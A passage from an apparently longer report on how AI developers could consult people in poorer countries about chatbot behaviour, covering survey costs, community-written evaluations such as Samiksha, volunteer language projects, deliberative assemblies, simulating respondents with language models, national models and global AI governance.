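| Cost with training, travel and survey staff | About $240,000 |

These are rough figures, since a small country like Malawi should have lower transport costs than the average.

The results would also be a little less precise than the sample size suggests, because neighbours tend to think alike. The usual correction is

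effective sample size = number of people / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of interviews in each area, and ρ measures how similar neighbours' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). If m is 8 and ρ is 0.05, the survey is about as precise as one of 890 people chosen independently, and the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points. Covering more areas with fewer interviews in each would improve precision but require more travel.

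Paying interviewers and respondents fairly would add little to the cost of a survey. At Afrobarometer's minimum of $25 a day, 16 interviewers would earn $10,400 for 26 days of training and fieldwork. Doubling their pay would raise the cost of fieldwork by about 11%. Giving each respondent $5 for an hour of their time would add another $6,000.

If each respondent compared ten pairs of chatbot replies, the developer would get 12,000 comparisons for about $8.50 each. Interviewers would have to read the replies aloud. At 150 words a minute, ten pairs would take eight minutes if each reply were 60 words long, but 40 minutes if each were 300 words. Few people would remember the first 300-word reply by the end of the second. The method therefore suits short replies and direct questions about how a chatbot should behave.

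A developer could build on existing surveys. In December 2025, Afrobarometer's Ugandan partner used money from the Danish embassy to survey about 2,400 people. EU-Africa Chamber's *Afrobarometer begins Round 11 surveys, aims to cover 40 African countries* describes a new round under way. AI companies could pay for questions in such surveys, although Afrobarometer would need to keep control of the wording to protect its independence.

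### Letting people write the tests

Afrobarometer lets each country add up to five main questions of its own. A committee writes the rest, because researchers can compare countries only if people everywhere answer the same questions. A concern that no one on the committee has thought of may therefore never appear in the survey.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) gives local people more control through Weval, a system for testing AI models. Doctors, teachers or community groups write questions that people might ask a chatbot and describe what a good answer should contain. They don't need to know how to program. Weval then uses the questions and descriptions to compare models.

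*Democracy and AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a test of AI models before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections. CIP worked with Factum, a Sri Lankan organisation, and local community groups to ask the models practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local details. A survey about values would probably not have revealed this, since people who don't know the polling rules can't complain when a model gets them wrong.

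CIP's largest project of this kind is Samiksha in India, which it runs with Microsoft Research and Karya, a company that pays people across the country for small digital tasks. Workers helped write more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages about health, farming, education and law. People have since judged models' answers over 100,000 times for accuracy, safety, usefulness, clarity and local relevance. A separate test of advice on reproductive and maternal health used three Indian languages and questions reviewed by 20 medical professionals.

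Human judgement on this scale need not be expensive. If each judgement took three minutes, 100,000 would take 5,000 hours. *Time* reported in 2023 that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. At that rate, the work would cost $25,000. Writing questions, checking answers and managing the project would cost extra.

It is less clear how much effect these tests have had. CIP says companies used its evaluations when tuning models and deciding on releases, but it doesn't name a model that changed as a result. Its plan for governments to use Samiksha's results when choosing which models to buy is more promising, because a company can ignore a critical report more easily than the loss of a contract.

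The tests do fill a gap. In *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026), representatives of AI companies described how they test their models, and none said their company had evaluated harms in many countries at once.

However, Samiksha mostly includes people's knowledge rather than their values. An Indian farmer can say whether advice about a pest makes sense on her land, and other farmers will often agree. But her neighbours may disagree about whether a chatbot should encourage her daughter to defy the family over a marriage. A developer could use the same workers to collect their conflicting views, but it would still need a rule for combining them.

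### Language communities

A model can't serve people well in a language it was barely trained on. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* notes that some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but relatively few web pages. Volunteers have tried to supply the missing data.

Masakhane, a network of researchers and language speakers, began building translation systems for African languages in 2019. It welcomed people with no formal training in the technology, and together they produced systems for more than 30 languages. Members could collect texts, train models or judge whether the translations sounded right. They chose problems and published research as well as supplying data.

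Cohere, a Canadian AI company, organised a larger project called Aya. About 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries wrote or corrected roughly 204,000 example questions and answers in 65 languages. In 2024 Cohere released the dataset and a model that covers 101 languages. Writing these examples gave the volunteers a chance to influence the model's tone and content as well as its grammar.

A few active volunteers did much of the work in some of Aya's languages, so the examples in those languages may reflect one social circle. Volunteering also favours people with free time and a good internet connection. Open data also lets any company train on contributors' work without asking what they think of the resulting product. A language community could use a licence that requires payment or consultation, but developers might then use other data instead.

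### Local deliberation

Surveys and examples mostly record what people already think. In a deliberative assembly, people learn about a question and discuss it before giving their views. In 2014 researchers held assemblies in two districts of eastern Uganda, each with about 200 randomly chosen residents, to discuss floods, landslides and population growth. Many of the residents couldn't read, so the organisers used a film to explain the proposals. A similar assembly could hear two chatbot replies to a pregnant teenager and discuss what is wrong with each.

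An assembly takes much more of people's time than a survey. A two-day assembly of 200 people takes 400 working days of participants' time, while 1,200 hour-long interviews take 150. The organisers also have to pay for food, travel, childcare and moderators who speak the local language. An assembly makes more sense for a few difficult questions than for rating thousands of responses.

People with more status can also dominate a discussion. Researchers who studied transcripts of village assemblies in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu found that women were less likely than men to speak or set the agenda. Separate groups for women, or private votes at the end, would reduce this problem. Organisers can also bias the outcome through the briefing, for example by describing an AI system's benefits in detail and its risks in one sentence.

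### Can a model stand in for the people?

Having a language model imitate survey respondents costs far less than sending interviewers to 150 places. A researcher tells the model that it is, say, a 40-year-old low-income woman in Jordan, then asks it survey questions. The answers look like survey data, but their accuracy varies between countries.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had nine open models imitate people in 59 countries. They described 2,420 groups by country and two other traits, such as age and education, and compared the models' predictions with those groups' real answers to 160 World Values Survey questions. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model predicts exactly the right share of people for each answer. They then measured how unevenly accuracy was spread between countries:

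inequality = standard deviation of the countries' accuracy scores / average accuracy

Average accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.74, depending on the model. Most models imitated people more accurately in richer countries with more internet use. The most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, was also one of the more unequal, with an inequality score of 0.049, compared with 0.029 for the most equal model. A model can also score well on equality by being equally inaccurate everywhere, so a good equality score means little unless the model is also accurate.

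The averages can hide failures such as GLM-4-9B's predictions for Iraq. More than 95% of Iraqis told interviewers they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but the model predicted around 40% for both countries. On more than half the questions, the answers it gave when imitating Iraqis were closer to Americans' actual answers than to Iraqis'.

The language of the question sometimes made a large difference. When Jian and colleagues asked in English whether Jordanians would choose freedom or security, Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100%. In Arabic, it gave security 79%, much closer to the 90% of real Jordanians who chose it. But using local languages sometimes helped speakers of one language much more than others, so the models were no more equal overall.

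The researchers also tested whether preference training would help, by training five models on comparisons judged by either people or an AI model. Neither kind of judgement systematically improved accuracy or equality, although human judgements usually preserved accuracy better. These results don't rule out that preference training can help. The human judgements came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, whose workers were mostly American, so there was little reason to expect the trained models to understand Jordanians better.

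Giving a model the same group's real answers to three related questions worked best. With one way of choosing those questions, GLM-4-9B's inequality score fell from 0.049 to 0.026. But this remedy requires surveying the people the model is supposed to replace. It could help researchers estimate a few missing answers in a country with good data, but would do much less for Eritrea, which Afrobarometer has never surveyed.

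Another group of researchers used several models to simulate the Global Preference Survey, which asked 80,337 people in 76 countries about traits such as patience and trust. They left out Morocco because their translation software didn't support Moroccan Arabic, and Cambodia because a pilot with GPT-3.5 produced many unusable answers. In each remaining country, they simulated only people who had taken the survey in the country's most common language. The combined results included all of the original respondents in Argentina and Australia, but only 48% of those in Ghana and 29% of those in Rwanda.

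The simulated answers also matched some traits better than others. In about 97% of countries, people who were more patient in real life tended to be more patient in the simulation. The same was true for trust in only about half the countries, as would be expected by chance.

Many of the models in these two studies are old, and newer ones would probably do better. Simulation could already help researchers find confusing questions before they pay interviewers. It shouldn't count as consultation, however accurate it becomes, because nobody in Rwanda has had a chance to raise an unexpected concern or refuse to take part.

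### Local versions and national models

A country can also seek control over the model itself. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI offers to work with governments on versions of its models that reflect local languages, laws and norms. It argues that few countries can build a leading model themselves. The only pilot it names is in Estonia, a high-income country, and is a version of ChatGPT for students that uses the local curriculum.

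OpenAI limits these changes. No version may help with persecution, mass surveillance or attempts to weaken people's participation in civic life. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If a law requires OpenAI to remove something from an answer, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

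These rules matter because local control may mean government control. Uganda's 2023 Anti-Homosexuality Act makes it a crime to promote homosexuality. A version of ChatGPT that followed such a law might withhold advice from a parent whose son has come out as gay. Even if a notice disclosed the omission, the parent would have to find the advice elsewhere. OpenAI makes this promise only for its own consumer products, so a chatbot that a ministry built on an OpenAI model might give no notice.

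An American company that overrules a government may protect that country's citizens, but they didn't elect the company. Developers have more reason to defer to a government that voters can remove and that courts and newspapers can challenge. In other countries, a national survey is better evidence of what people want than a letter from a minister. Afrobarometer follows a similar principle by refusing to change its survey questions when a government asks.

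Some countries build their own models to avoid depending on foreign companies. India has subsidised computing power for Sarvam, an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages. Singapore's national AI programme develops SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia, and has based some versions on open models from Google and Alibaba. Starting from an existing model saves a lot of money, but the new model may keep many of the original's values.

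Extra training in a language may not change those values much. Jian and colleagues examined versions of Meta's Llama 2 that another team had trained further on six languages. Arabic training improved how accurately the model imitated people in Arabic-speaking countries by an average of about 1.6%. Accuracy rose by 3.4% for Morocco but fell by about 1.2% for Jordan. Countries that share a language may still need different data, and a model built for one country will not suit every group in that country.

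### Seats in global governance

In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva and invited all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants in a later policy discussion saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence how the world governs AI. Others found the discussion too abstract.

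In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers had received, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A seat for Kenya's government would therefore not automatically mean that Kenyan campaigners' priorities were represented. Submissions are not opinion polls, however, so the difference in rankings doesn't prove that governments misrepresent their citizens.

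The Dialogue has little power over the companies that build AI. It has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Governments without such machines can speak at the United Nations, but they have more influence when they act together as customers or regulators.

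Campaign groups from the Global South had asked for larger changes. Three days before the Dialogue, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance published *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They argued that the AI industry takes labour, minerals, land, energy and water from poorer regions without giving people there power over the results. They called for an end to this extraction, action against corporate impunity, fairer rules on data and investment in publicly owned computing power. They also wanted AI cooperation to follow a principle from climate negotiations, under which all countries share responsibility but some must do more than others.

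Surveys can make a model more useful to people, but they can't settle who owns it or where its profits go. A developer could run an excellent survey in 38 African countries and change its model accordingly without meeting any of these demands, because none of them concerns how a chatbot should talk.

### Token participation and local elites

Consultation can also be part of the extraction these groups describe. Zhang and Lu warn in *Beyond Preference Aggregation* (2026) that even well-meant efforts to include diverse values can turn people's lives into data for others to use. A company might pay villagers for an afternoon, take their answers abroad and sell them a product they had no power to reject. This is a serious objection to consulting people and never returning, but leaving them out would give them even less influence.

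Developers can reduce the danger by deciding beforehand which choice the answers will affect and who will report back. Afrobarometer requires its national partners to present their findings publicly in their own countries, and its network held 49 public events in 2025. It also publishes its data for anyone to use. Opposition parties, journalists and residents can therefore use the results even if the government ignores them. An AI company could do the same in the areas where it held interviews.

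Zhang and Lu also object to treating a country or "the Global South" as if its people shared one set of preferences. A well-paid technology worker and a content moderator in the same city may experience AI very differently. Zhang and Lu would give more authority to people who face greater harm, such as moderators and speakers of neglected languages. But they don't explain how to compare those harms or choose who speaks for each group, so a developer would still need a way to do both.

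Recruiting through professional networks tends to reach people who are easy to contact. Popken and Raman interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about using language models in law, journalism and education. They found that those in the Global South often used the models for more ambitious tasks than their counterparts in richer countries. The findings are useful for understanding these professions, but a lawyer in Nairobi may know little about what a herder in northern Kenya wants from a chatbot.

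Random selection works well against this problem when choosing who answers the questions, but educated people usually still write them. An organiser could draw 30 people from a household survey, pay them to spend a few days writing questions with a local moderator, and put those questions to the next national sample. The group would raise subjects that a developer might miss, and the national sample's answers would show how many others share their concerns.

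Outside funders can still influence which subjects get studied, and their money can disappear quickly. Sweden's aid agency supplied about a third of Afrobarometer's grants and donations in 2025. The United States Institute of Peace's contribution fell from nearly $1.8 million in 2024 to about $81,000 in 2025. If AI companies became major funders, they could protect the work by paying several years in advance into a fund they don't control. Otherwise, a company might stop paying for surveys after one embarrassed it.
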